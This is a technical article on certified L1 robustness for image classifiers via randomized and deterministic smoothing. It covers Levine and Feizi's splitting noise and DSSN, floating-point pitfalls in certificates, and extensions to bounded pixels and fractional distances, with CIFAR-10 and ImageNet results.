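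Splitting noise could make it easier for an image network to distinguish black areas from white ones, because the network's first layer computes weighted sums of neighbouring values. If that layer averages independent noisy values at σ = 3.5, the expected averages for black and white differ by 1 under uniform noise, and each value has a standard deviation of 3.5. Under splitting noise, the averages differ by 0.041, but the standard deviation is 0.080 because most values are exactly 1/2. Averaging therefore needs about three times as many pixels under uniform noise to separate black from white equally well. A network could avoid this disadvantage of uniform noise by discarding all values inside the band before averaging, but it would have to learn both ends of the band precisely.

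People may have a similar difficulty with uniform noise. Levine and Feizi show ImageNet photographs with uniform and splitting noise at σ = 3.5, and find the ones with splitting noise somewhat easier to make out. But they had to compress the pixel range of the uniform-noise images to display them, which lowers their contrast.

Their comparison of uniform noise with splitting noise with independent cuts is better evidence. Both methods use the same certificate formula and sampling procedure, so they differ only in the form of the noisy images. They performed about equally at weak and intermediate noise, but splitting noise was clearly better at strong noise. This fits the explanation, because the band appears only when σ exceeds 0.29 and widens steadily as σ grows.

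### A trained denoiser did not close the gap

Since g is such a simple function of one pixel, a network might be able to learn it with a separate component for it. Levine and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10 by placing a denoising network in front of the classifier, which is a Wide ResNet in their released code. They used the method and default settings of Salman and colleagues, who developed such denoisers in 2020 to make existing classifiers usable for smoothing.

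They trained the denoiser in three ways:

- **Stability denoising** trains it to make a fixed classifier give the same output for the denoised image as for the clean one. The training never compares pixel values directly.
- **Mean squared error (MSE) denoising** trains it to reproduce the clean pixel values, and then passes its output to a classifier that has seen only clean images.
- **MSE denoising with retraining** begins in the same way, but then trains a new classifier on noisy images with the denoiser in place. The denoiser continues to learn along with it.

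The second and third ways should suit the purpose best, because training a denoiser to recover pixel values directly encourages it to learn which noisy values are uninformative. Yet at σ of 2.0 and above, independent splitting noise still outperformed uniform noise with every kind of denoiser. The one apparent exception is MSE denoising without retraining at σ = 3.5, where the curve for uniform noise is higher at large radii. But that classifier's ordinary accuracy was about 10%, no better than always returning the same label on a dataset of ten classes.

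Levine and Feizi suggest that uniform noise may be harder for the denoiser to learn as well. The gap can be closed, because applying g to each pixel would turn independent uniform noise into splitting noise. But ordinary training did not find this function in the experiment, even with the denoiser added. The form in which a classifier receives the noise therefore matters in practice, although the radius formula does not depend on it.

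### Why additive noise cannot share one random number

At λ = 0.5, the noisy values of a single pixel have the same distribution under splitting noise and uniform noise, apart from the change of scale. Even so, uniform noise cannot use one random number for all pixels, as Levine and Feizi show with a two-pixel counterexample.

Suppose the original image is (0.8, 0.2) and the attacked image is (0.6, 0.4), an L1 distance of 0.4. The same random number ε, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, is added to both pixels. The base classifier votes for a label when the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4. This noise leaves the difference between the pixels unchanged, at 0.6 for the original image and 0.2 for the attacked one, so the label's share of the vote falls from 100% to 0%. With λ = 0.5, the Lipschitz constant would be 1, so the share should have fallen by at most 40 percentage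 points.

A much smaller change can have the same effect. If the classifier's threshold is 0.59 instead of 0.4, moving each pixel by 0.01 reverses every vote. Shared additive noise hides an image's overall brightness but preserves all the differences between its pixels, and a classifier can rely on those differences alone.

Now apply one shared cut, uniform between 0 and 1, to the same two images and use the same classifier.

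| Cut | Share of draws | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20% | no vote | no vote |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | vote | no vote |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% | vote | vote |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20% | vote | no vote |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20% | no vote | no vote |

If the cut falls between an image's two pixels, their noisy values differ by exactly 1/2, and the classifier votes for the label. Otherwise both pixels get the same noisy value, and the classifier does not vote for the label. The label gets 60% of the votes on the original image and 20% on the attacked one, a fall of 40 points, which is the most the certificate allows. No single noisy copy shows the original difference between the pixels. That difference affects only how often a cut separates them, and this frequency changes gradually.

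The match between the two noises therefore holds for each pixel but generally fails for whole images. Levine and Feizi prove that, at λ = 0.5, the two methods produce the same noisy images, up to scale, only if the noise is independent across pixels in both. A noisy image made with splitting noise determines its cuts, as in the first table, so every original image that could have produced it had those same cuts and was equally likely to produce it. Once the scale is adjusted, these originals fill a cube around the noisy image. Additive noise is equally likely to produce the noisy image from every point of that cube only if the noise is uniform over a cube, which makes it independent across pixels.

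Independent uniform noise does allow exact evaluation if the base classifier is simple enough. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for classifiers that add up many small rules, each comparing one input value with a threshold. The contributions of different inputs are then independent, so a computer can work out the distribution of their sum step by step. This method doesn't work for deep networks because they combine their inputs in more complicated ways.

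## Evaluating splitting noise exactly, without sampling

The certificate for splitting noise remains valid when one shared random number determines the cuts for all pixels. For 8-bit images, this number needs only a few hundred or a few thousand possible values, so a computer can try them all and count the votes. Levine and Feizi call the method Deterministic Smoothing with Splitting Noise (DSSN). On CIFAR-10, it certified more images than uniform noise at every radius they report, and at the highest noise level it took about a thirtieth of the time.

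### The algorithm

Let q be the number of steps between the darkest and brightest pixel values, which is 255 for 8-bit images. Every pixel value is then a multiple of 1/q. DSSN places its cuts at the half-steps 1/(2q), 3/(2q) and so on up to 2λ − 1/(2q). This gives 2λq possible cuts, none of which coincides with a pixel value. Since 2λq must be a whole number, Levine and Feizi round λ down slightly where necessary.

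If an attacker changes a pixel by m levels, exactly m of the 2λq possible cuts lie between the old value and the new one. A random cut therefore separates the two values with probability m/(2λq) = |δ_i|/(2λ), and the proof for splitting noise applies unchanged.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, draw a pseudorandom offset v_i for each pixel value, a multiple of 1/q between 0 and 2λ − 1/q. Keep these offsets for as long as the classifier is in use.
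2. To classify an image, set the shared number s to the first of the 2λq possible cuts.
3. Give pixel value i the cut s + v_i, subtracting 2λ if the sum exceeds 2λ, and replace the value with the centre of its piece.
4. Run the network on the resulting image and record its label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other value of s, and return the label with the most votes.

The table shows every run for a toy image with two pixels, which have values 0.25 and 0.75 and offsets 0 and 0.5. There are five grey levels (q = 4) and λ is 0.625, so the network runs five times.

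| Shared number | Cut for pixel 1 | Pixel 1 becomes | Cut for pixel 2 | Pixel 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.8125 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.875 | 0.4375 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.4375 | 0.125 | 0.5625 |
| 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.6875 |

Over the five runs, each pixel uses each of the five cuts exactly once. Suppose an attacker raises pixel 1 by one level, from 0.25 to 0.5. Only the cut at 0.375 lies between these values, so the network receives a different image in the second run and the same images in the other four.

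In general, an attack that adds up to k levels over the whole image can change at most k votes. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two. If n_A and n_B are the vote counts of the top two labels, the certified radius is therefore half the lead, measured in pixel levels:

r = (n_A − n_B)/(2q).

This is the formula λ(p_A − p_B) from before, with the probabilities written as vote counts. An L1 radius of 1 requires a lead of 510 votes on 8-bit images.

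Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed order. This lets them certify robustness to attacks of size exactly r as well as smaller ones. A class that would lose the tie must lead by one more vote.

Training still uses random numbers. Each epoch trains the network on every image once, with one random value of s per image and the same offsets used at test time. Levine and Feizi generate the offsets from a seed, so they need to store only the seed with the classifier. The seed can be public, because the proof holds for any offsets chosen in advance, even if the attacker knows them.

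### Why the offsets differ between pixels

One common cut for all pixels would also be valid, but the earlier example at λ = 2 showed that the classifier may then return the same label for every input. This happens at any λ above 1, because more than half of the runs are blank. At σ = 3.5, 2,836 of the 3,091 runs would be blank. For λ between 0.5 and 1, the blank runs are a minority, but they still contribute the same votes to every image.

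When pixels have different offsets, their cuts fall within the pixel range in different runs. Each run therefore preserves information about a different subset of the pixels.

The choice of offsets has little effect on certified accuracy. Levine and Feizi trained and certified their CIFAR-10 networks with three seeds, and the best certified accuracies at each radius differed by at most 0.65 percentage points.

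### Earlier deterministic methods

Levine and Feizi had also counted how many votes an attacker can affect in earlier defences against patch attacks, in which the attacker completely controls one small region of the image, and against the insertion or deletion of training examples. In both cases, they arranged the votes so that the corrupted part could affect only a limited number of them. DSSN extends this counting to an attacker who may change every pixel a little.

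Researchers had already evaluated smoothing exactly for simple base classifiers, such as linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers. In 2020, Kao and colleagues proposed a deterministic L2 certificate for neural networks, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with dimension. They therefore smooth only a low-dimensional layer inside the network and need another method to bound the layers before it. They considered their approach unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Levine and Feizi describe DSSN as the first deterministic form of smoothing for a norm-based attack to accept any base classifier and avoid this exponential growth.

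### What an exact count adds

With sampling, each image's certificate can have up to a 0.001 probability of being false, so up to ten of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could receive false certificates on average. DSSN has no such failure probability. It also returns the same label every time, whereas sampling may give different answers when the vote is close.

The count gives p_B as well as p_A, which is the larger practical benefit. If the top label has 45% of the vote and the runner-up has 20%, the certified radius is 0.25λ. At λ = 2, the network runs 1,020 times, the top label leads by 255 votes (459 to 204), and the certified radius is 0.5. The usual sampling procedure abstains on this image because p_A is below one half.

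Removing the statistical error in p_A matters much less. In the earlier example for uniform noise, the confidence bound with 100,000 samples reduced the radius from 1.6 to 1.59. Exact counting therefore helps most when the top label has less than half of the vote, or only slightly more, and the other votes are spread over several labels.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi retrained the uniform-noise networks using Yang and colleagues' code, and their results came within 1.5 percentage points of the published ones. They then trained DSSN networks with the same architecture and settings. For each radius, the table gives the best certified accuracy over 15 noise levels from σ = 0.15 to σ = 3.5, with the same classifier's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

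| L1 radius | Uniform | Uniform, stability training | DSSN | DSSN, stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.5% (84.0%) | 71.1% (78.8%) | 72.3% (81.5%) | 71.2% (79.0%) |
| 1.0 | 58.4% (78.7%) | 60.4% (74.3%) | 63.1% (77.9%) | 61.0% (71.3%) |
| 1.5 | 50.7% (73.1%) | 52.9% (65.9%) | 56.2% (71.2%) | 54.2% (66.0%) |
| 2.0 | 43.2% (73.1%) | 47.1% (63.3%) | 51.3% (68.0%) | 49.4% (64.3%) |
| 2.5 | 33.2% (69.6%) | 42.3% (57.5%) | 46.8% (65.4%) | 45.5% (59.9%) |
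| 3.0 | 26.0% (62.5%) | 38.6% (57.5%) | 42.7% (65.4%) | 42.7% (57.2%) |
| 3.5 | 20.7% (53.4%) | 33.8% (57.5%) | 38.3% (65.4%) | 39.5% (56.3%) |
| 4.0 | 17.1% (53.4%) | 27.1% (57.5%) | 33.6% (65.4%) | 36.5% (55.0%) |

With the better training method for each, DSSN's certified accuracy is higher than that of uniform noise by about 1 percentage point at a radius of 0.5 and by 9 points at 4.0. Without stability training, DSSN certifies almost twice as many images as uniform noise at 4.0. At radii of 1.0 and above, DSSN trained only on CIFAR-10 also matches or beats the best results that Yang and colleagues obtained with uniform noise and additional data.

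DSSN achieves its large radii with less loss of clean accuracy than uniform noise. At σ = 3.5, without stability training, the DSSN classifier labels 65.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 53.4% for uniform noise. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the uniform-noise figure comes from a vote over 64 noisy copies of each image, while the DSSN figure is exact.

Stability training improves the uniform results at every radius, but it lowers the DSSN results at radii below 3.0 and improves them only at 3.5 and 4.0. Levine and Feizi do not determine the cause. At a radius of 3.0, DSSN has the same certified accuracy with and without stability training, but its ordinary accuracy is 8 points higher without it, so a designer who wants that radius has good reason to skip it.

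Without stability training, every DSSN result at a radius of 2.5 or more comes from σ = 3.5, the strongest noise tested. Stronger noise might therefore have certified more images at the largest radii.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi plot certified accuracy at σ = 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. DSSN has higher certified accuracy than uniform noise at all three levels, with and without stability training. At strong noise, stability training seems to reduce DSSN's ordinary accuracy. The test set is the same 500 images that Cohen and colleagues used, so chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of up to about 2 percentage points. Levine and Feizi's released code includes the ImageNet certificate data but not the trained networks.

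### Exact counting and easier images

DSSN benefits both from the exact count and from images that are easier to classify under strong noise. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results for sampled splitting noise with independent cuts help separate these effects.

| Noise level | Uniform noise and sampled splitting noise | Sampled splitting noise and DSSN |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (σ = 0.15) | little difference | little difference |
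| Medium | about equal | DSSN clearly better |
| High | splitting noise clearly better | DSSN better, by a smaller margin |

Levine and Feizi therefore attribute DSSN's lead at medium noise levels mainly to removing estimation error, and most of its lead at high noise levels to the easier images. At very low noise levels, uniform noise was slightly better than DSSN when both used stability training.

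This comparison does not completely isolate the effect of exact counting, because the two kinds of splitting noise use separately trained networks. A DSSN network is trained on only 2λq patterns of cuts, always with the same offsets, and might learn to recognize them, whereas training with independent cuts produces a new pattern every time. Applying the sampling procedure to the DSSN network would show how much of the gap comes from counting alone.

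Exact counting helps less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, especially at high noise. This is a little surprising, since ImageNet votes can spread over 1,000 classes, so one might expect knowing p_B to help more.

### Running time and limits

The number of network runs is 2λq, or about 883σ for 8-bit images. It does not depend on how many pixels the image has.

| σ | λ | Runs for DSSN | Runs for sampled certification |
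|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 132 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 441 | 100,000 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 883 | 100,000 |
| 3.5 | 6.06 | 3,091 | 100,000 |

On one NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 3.5 took 0.41 seconds with DSSN and 13.44 seconds with uniform noise. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for 100,000 runs on ImageNet, so 3,091 runs would take about 3.4 seconds at that rate.

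The compute DSSN needs grows in proportion to λ, while the compute for sampling stays the same, but DSSN would need less until σ reached about 113. For predicting a label without a certified radius, sampling usually needs only about 100 runs, whereas DSSN needs most or all of its runs to determine which label wins. Sampling would therefore be faster for a system that needs many labels and few certificates.

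DSSN also requires quantized data, and its certificate covers only attacked images whose values lie on the same grid as the original's. This is a mild condition for image files, but it excludes measurements that can take any value. A finer grid also makes the method slower. For 16-bit images, q is 65,535, so even σ = 0.5 would require about 113,500 runs, more than the sampling procedure uses.

Rounding continuous data to a grid does not solve this problem for L1 distance. A tiny change can push a value across a rounding threshold, which changes the rounded value by a whole level. If many values lie close to their thresholds, an attacker can push them all across with a very small total change, and the rounded images end up far apart.

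### Floating-point error

Smoothing theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can lead to false certificates.

Their simplest example classifies a single number. The base classifier subtracts a = 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns label 1 if the result exactly equals the input and label 0 otherwise. It would always return 1 in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic it returns 1 for practically all noisy copies of a and for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certifies label 1 within a distance of 1.26 from a, yet the smoothed classifier returns label 0 at the input 0, which is only 0.82 from a.

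The error arises when the computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum. The rounding leaves a trace of the original value in the last binary digits, which a base classifier can use to identify which image a noisy copy came from. As a result, the noisy copies of two nearby images can be almost entirely distinct in floating-point arithmetic, even though in theory they overlap almost completely. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein find another image that differs by at most two levels per pixel value, and estimate a probability of only about 2 in 10 million that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the other image.

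They used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The standard procedure certifies it at an L2 radius of 3 on all 1,000 test images, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could combine such a construction with an ordinary network to fake certificates on a known test set.

The examples use Gaussian noise, but the same rounding occurs when a computer adds Laplace or uniform noise to a pixel value, so the L1 certificates for additive noise have the same weakness. Voráček and Hein cite a precedent from 2012, when Mironov used the last digits of Laplace noise to break a differential privacy guarantee.

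Their remedy for quantized images is to round the noisy values to whole pixel levels and draw the rounded noise directly as integers. Adding two integers involves no rounding, so it leaves no trace. In the example above, the corrected procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6. For ordinary networks, the correction changes certified accuracy by at most about one percentage point in their tests. This small change suggests, but does not prove, that ordinary training does not produce networks that use the trace. The corrected procedure takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82 if all images reuse the same noise.

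DSSN avoids this problem because it never adds noise to a pixel value. A computer can compare pixel levels with cuts as integers, and the noisy value depends only on the cuts and on which piece contains the pixel. If no cut separates two images, the network receives identical inputs for both. An exact count also requires the network to return the same label whenever it receives the same input. Some operations on graphics cards add numbers in a varying order, which could change the label when two scores are nearly equal, so the implementation must be deterministic.

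Rounding also affects certificates that do not use smoothing. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network checked by a well-known verification program. As a defence, they proposed interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower limits on the rounding error. They also reported attacks on randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce these and suspect that some of the supposed adversarial examples arose by chance, because the attack tries many candidates and judges each by a random vote without a confidence bound.

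### Cheaper certificates for Gaussian smoothing

Gaussian smoothing of deep networks still relies on sampling, and several researchers have tried to reduce the computation this takes. One approach stops sampling once the result is clear enough. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Voráček's 2024 method of this kind reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds. Its certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and it kept the usual guarantee for each image.

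In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) replace sampling at test time with a second network. They record how the base classifier votes on noisy copies of the training images, then train the second network to predict these vote shares from the clean image. Its predictions can be too high, so they compare them with sampled votes on a separate set of images to choose a safety margin m. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q_A − m), where q_A is the predicted share of the top label. One run of the second network replaces up to 10,000 runs of the base classifier, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of what sampling gives. The saved runs make up for the initial sampling and training after about 100,000 images.

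The margin makes the radius valid for most images drawn from the same source as those used to choose it, but not for every image. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the second network. An attacked image does not come from that source, so the second network might label it differently even inside the certified radius.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a quick test that does take attacked images into account. It limits how often, on average over future inputs, the test approves an image whose label an attacker has changed. On ImageNet, with a limit of 5% and an L2 radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs certified 70% of images. The quick test approved 56% with 51 runs, 50 of them only to choose the label. Using the full procedure whenever the quick test rejected an image raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 runs. DSSN can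 certify an image at σ = 0.5 with 441 runs, and its guarantee has no exceptions, but it covers L1 distance rather than L2.

The "Laplace-Bridged" smoothing of Lin and colleagues is named after a formula that converts a Gaussian distribution into a distribution over class probabilities, not after Laplace noise. Its theory covers Gaussian noise and L2 distance. The method reduces the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet.

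However, its estimates differ greatly from the network's real vote. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0, but they get only 8.4% when they sample the votes directly. A valid lower bound on the vote could not give a certified accuracy so far above the sampled one. They also apply the method to L1 distance with Laplace and uniform noise, and report 81.0% for uniform noise at a radius of 3.0 on CIFAR-10, where DSSN certifies 42.7%. Direct sampling with uniform noise on networks trained without noise gives 9.1% at that radius, so the 81.0% is not evidence of a better L1 certificate.

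## Extending the certificates: bounded pixel values and other distances

The worst attack on uniform noise changes one pixel value by the whole L1 budget, which is impossible in a valid image if the budget is above 1. The standard certificate still covers such attacks, so its radius is smaller than it needs to be.

In 2023, Voracek and Hein derived new formulas for certificates that cover only altered images with pixel values inside the allowed range, since a system can trivially detect values outside it. They report significant gains in certified L1 robustness without retraining the classifier or changing the noise. A system can also clip incoming values to the range instead of rejecting the image. The guarantee still holds because clipping never moves an altered image further from the original.

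### Uniform noise on valid images

For uniform noise, the gain follows from the overlap of the two cubes. An attack δ costs the top label at most V = 1 − Π(1 − |δ_i|/2λ) of the vote. Merging two changes into one raises V, so the attacker still concentrates the budget as far as possible, but each change now stops at 1. If r is a whole number, the best attack turns r values from black to white or from white to black, and

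V = 1 − (1 − 1/(2λ))^r.

If r is not whole, the remainder goes on one more value and contributes a factor of its own.

Let 2λ = 6. An attack of size 2 removes 2/6 = 0.333 of the vote without the limit on pixel values, but only 1 − (5/6)² = 0.306 with it, because the attacker has to change two values by 1 each. The top label therefore needs 80.6% of the vote for a radius of 2, instead of 83.3%. For a unanimous vote, the limit raises the largest possible radius from λ = 3 to about 3.8. Three changes of 1 leave the top label with (5/6)³ = 57.9% of the vote, and the attacker has to change a fourth value by about 0.8 to bring it down to one half.

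Radii up to 1 do not improve, because a single black or white pixel value can change by the full radius. Narrow majorities gain little. As λ grows, the new radius approaches −2λ·ln(1.5 − p_A), which is 5% larger than the old one at p_A = 0.6, 28% larger at 0.9 and 39% larger for a unanimous vote.

Grey values restrict the attacker further, because a value of 0.5 can move by at most 0.5. An attack of size 2 on a uniformly grey image therefore has to change four values, and it removes only 0.294 of the vote. A certificate that uses the image's own values can be slightly larger still.

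The accuracies published for uniform noise in 2021 show roughly how much this matters. At σ = 3.5, an image has a radius of 4 against valid images exactly when its old radius is at least 2λV = 3.53. The CIFAR-10 network trained at that noise level certified 20.7% of images at an old radius of 3.5 and 17.1% at 4.0, so by interpolation its new certified accuracy at radius 4.0 is about 20.5%. For the network with stability training, the same calculation gives a rise from 27.1% to at least 33%, close to DSSN's 36.5%.

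### Gaussian noise gains more

If no pixel value changes by more than 1, then δ_i² is at most |δ_i|, so the L2 distance is at most the square root of the L1 distance. An L2 radius R of 1 or more therefore gives an L1 radius of at least R² on valid images. For example, an L2 radius of 2 covers every valid attack with an L1 distance below 4. The earlier result that Gaussian noise guarantees no larger a radius in L1 than in L2 applies only when attacks may move pixel values outside the valid range.

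The table gives the share of the vote that the top label needs at σ = 3.5.

| L1 radius | Uniform, any change | Uniform, valid images | Gaussian, any change | Gaussian, valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 65.8% | 71.6% | 65.7% |
| 3 | 74.7% | 72.8% | 80.4% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 83.0% | 79.1% | 87.3% | 71.6% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 90.3% | 95.7% | 75.8% |
| 8 | impossible | 99.8% | 98.9% | 79.0% |

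Changing four pixels across their full range shifts the Gaussian noise distribution only twice as far as changing one. Under uniform noise, each further change removes nearly as much of the vote as the one before. The pixel limit therefore reverses the ranking of the two formulas at large radii, putting the Gaussian one ahead. Gaussian noise may still not certify more images, because networks classify images with uniform noise more accurately at equal σ. But with the pixel limit, a Gaussian defence that does well at an L2 radius of 2 is also competitive at an L1 radius of 4.

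Laplace noise gains as well, since spreading a change over several values weakens the attack, though its new radius has no formula this simple.

### Why DSSN gains almost nothing

Splitting noise with independent cuts gains exactly as much as uniform noise, because two images are identical after the cuts with probability Π(1 − |δ_i|/2λ). This equality does not hold for the deterministic version.

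With 2λ = 6 as before, an 8-bit image needs 1,530 runs. Turning one black value white changes the network's input in 255 of them, a sixth of the total. With independent cuts, two such changes sometimes affect the same noisy copy, and this overlap lowers the loss from 0.333 to 0.306. With DSSN's fixed offsets, an attacker can choose two values whose cuts never fall inside the pixel range in the same run. The two changes then affect 510 runs, a third of the total. About two thirds of all pairs of values have suitable offsets, and the attacker may know the offsets.

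An image has thousands of values, so larger attacks can avoid overlap in the same way. The union bound behind DSSN's certificate is therefore nearly exact even for valid images, and DSSN's advantage over uniform noise shrinks once both certificates account for the limit on pixel values.

### Attacks on a few values

Because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, L1 certificates can also cover an attacker who may change a few values by any amount within that range. Changing k values moves the image by at most k in L1 distance, so a certified radius of k covers every such attack. DSSN certifies 42.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 3, including against attacks at a distance of exactly 3. For those images, replacing all three colour channels of any one pixel can't change the predicted label.

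Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, describe the geometry behind this. The images that an attacker can reach by changing a few pixels do not form a convex set. The smallest convex set that contains them is the intersection of the box of allowed pixel values with a shape like an L1 ball, stretched by different amounts in different directions. They use this set to verify networks directly, without smoothing. In high dimensions, the box removes almost none of the stretched shape's volume, but the part it removes can still matter a great deal for smoothing because it includes the corners, where the worst attacks on uniform noise lie.

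### Distances that penalize small changes

L1 distance is the same whether one pixel value changes by 1 or 255 pixel values each change by one level (1/255). In 2022, Levine and Feizi extended splitting noise to distances that are larger when the same total change is spread over more pixel values. These distances sum |δ_i|^p, where δ_i is the change to the i-th pixel value and p is between 0 and 1.

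| Attack | p = 1 (L1) | p = 1/2 | p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one value changes by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| four values change by 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 255 values change by one level | 1 | 16 | 40 |

As p approaches 0, every change counts as 1 whatever its size, so the distance is the number of changed values. Levine and Feizi describe fractional distances as a soft version of that count, in which slight changes to extra pixels count for less than full changes. They suggest that this may suit physical attacks, but note that no attacks designed for fractional distances have appeared in practice.

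Published radii usually refer to the sum Σ|δ_i|^p raised to the power 1/p. An ℓ1/2 radius of 80 therefore means that Σ√|δ_i| may reach √80, or about 8.9, enough to change eight values across their full range or about 140 by one level each.

### Varying the spacing of the cuts

Let Λ be the spacing between cuts, which is 2λ in the L1 method. A cut separates two pixel values a distance z apart with probability min(z/Λ, 1). This probability rises linearly with z until it reaches 1, then stays there. Averaging it over several spacings gives a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens out, as z^p does.

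To match z^p/α exactly, where α of at least 1 sets the strength of the noise, the method draws a spacing for each pixel value as follows:

- with probability (1 − p)/α, Λ lies between 0 and 1 with density pΛ^(p−1);
- with probability p/α, Λ is 1, which gives a single cut at a random point;
- in all other cases there is no cut, and the network learns nothing about the value.

The first case separates two values at distance z with a total probability of (z^p − pz)/α, and the second adds pz/α, which gives z^p/α. By the union bound, two images look different to the network with probability at most Σ|δ_i|^p/α. The average vote for any label is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1/α in this distance, and the prediction is safe as long as

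Σ|δ_i|^p < α(p_A − p_B)/2.

At α = 18, the L1 method with Λ = 18 gives one value in 18 a single cut. With p = 1/2, one value in 18 is still cut, but half of these cut values have a finer spacing, which is below 0.25 half the time. The network therefore receives more precise information about the same number of values. On CIFAR-10 without stability training, ordinary accuracy at α = 18 is 60.4% for the L1 method, 70.6% for p = 1/2 and 74.6% for p = 1/3.

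The same construction works for any distance that is a sum of increasing, concave functions of the changes δ_i, each with values between 0 and 1. It cannot produce an L2 certificate, because halving the distance between two values reduces the probability that random cuts separate them by at most half, while a bound based on δ_i² would need that probability to fall to a quarter. Levine and Feizi leave deterministic L2 certification at ImageNet scale as an open problem.

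### Exact evaluation with unequal probabilities

DSSN steps every pixel value through the same list of equally likely cut positions, each from its own starting point. When the spacing varies, combinations of spacing and position have unequal probabilities, so they do not fit such a list.

One remedy is to use the same spacing for all pixels in each run and weight the runs. Levine and Feizi found that this certifies fewer images. The method only averages several L1 classifiers, so it makes little use of the new distance.

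They instead fix the number of runs B and allow only probabilities that are multiples of 1/B. A combination with probability 3/B appears three times in a list of B entries, and each pixel value again has its own starting point in the list. They use an optimization program to choose the entries so that the probability of separating two values is as close as possible to z^p/α without ever exceeding it. Any shortfall gives the network less information but leaves the certificate valid. With 1,000 entries, the shortfall was at most 0.02.

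The experiments used 1,000α runs, or 18,000 at α = 18. The L1 method needs 4,590 at the same α.

### Certified accuracy for fractional distances

An L1 certificate implies a fractional one. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so √|δ_i| is at least |δ_i|, and an L1 radius of 4.5 covers every attack with Σ√|δ_i| below 4.5. Levine and Feizi used DSSN's L1 certificates this way as their baseline. The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over all noise levels, with or without stability training.

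| ℓ1/2 radius | Limit on Σ√\|δ_i\| | DSSN | Varied spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| 40 | 6.3 | 28.7% | 42.3% |
| 60 | 7.7 | 20.8% | 34.4% |
| 80 | 8.9 | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Varied spacing certifies about 14 percentage points more images at most radii. Certified accuracy falls steeply at the end because the certifiable radius has a maximum, as it does for uniform noise. At α = 18, even a unanimous vote allows a sum of only 9, which corresponds to an ℓ1/2 radius of 81. For p = 1/3, the advantage at a radius of 720 is also more than 14 points, and ordinary accuracy is higher by the same margin. On ImageNet, one network certified many images at an ℓ1/2 radius close to 80 and still labelled more than half of the clean images correctly.

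An ℓ1/2 certificate is also useful against attacks that change only a few pixel values. A radius of 20 covers any change to four pixel values, so the new method protects 49.8% of CIFAR-10 images against that attack, compared with about 36% for DSSN's L1 certificate.

For p = 0, the network receives each value either exactly or not at all. This is a deterministic version of randomized ablation, an earlier defence that hides most of the pixels. It certifies somewhat fewer images than the random version but runs much faster.

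### L1 results since 2021

The DSSN column above also extends the 2021 L1 results, because it gives certified accuracy at L1 radii equal to the limits in the second column. The 2021 experiments stopped at σ = 3.5 and a radius of 4.0, where DSSN certified 36.5% of CIFAR-10 images. The 2022 experiments used noise up to λ = 9 (σ = 5.2), and a network with stability training certified 35.6% of images at an L1 radius of 4.5 and 20.8% at 7.7. The stronger noise extended the range considerably, but this network labels only 50.1% of clean images correctly.

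No proved L1 result published between 2024 and December 2026 appears to exceed the splitting-noise figures of 2021 and 2022. The 2023 improvement for valid images also appears to stand. Lin and colleagues' 2026 method does not change this, because its estimates describe a linear approximation of the network, not the network's own votes.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) seeks robustness to both L1 and L2 attacks at once. It trains networks on noise that combines a normal and a uniform distribution, with a penalty that keeps the training noise similar to the noise used for certification.

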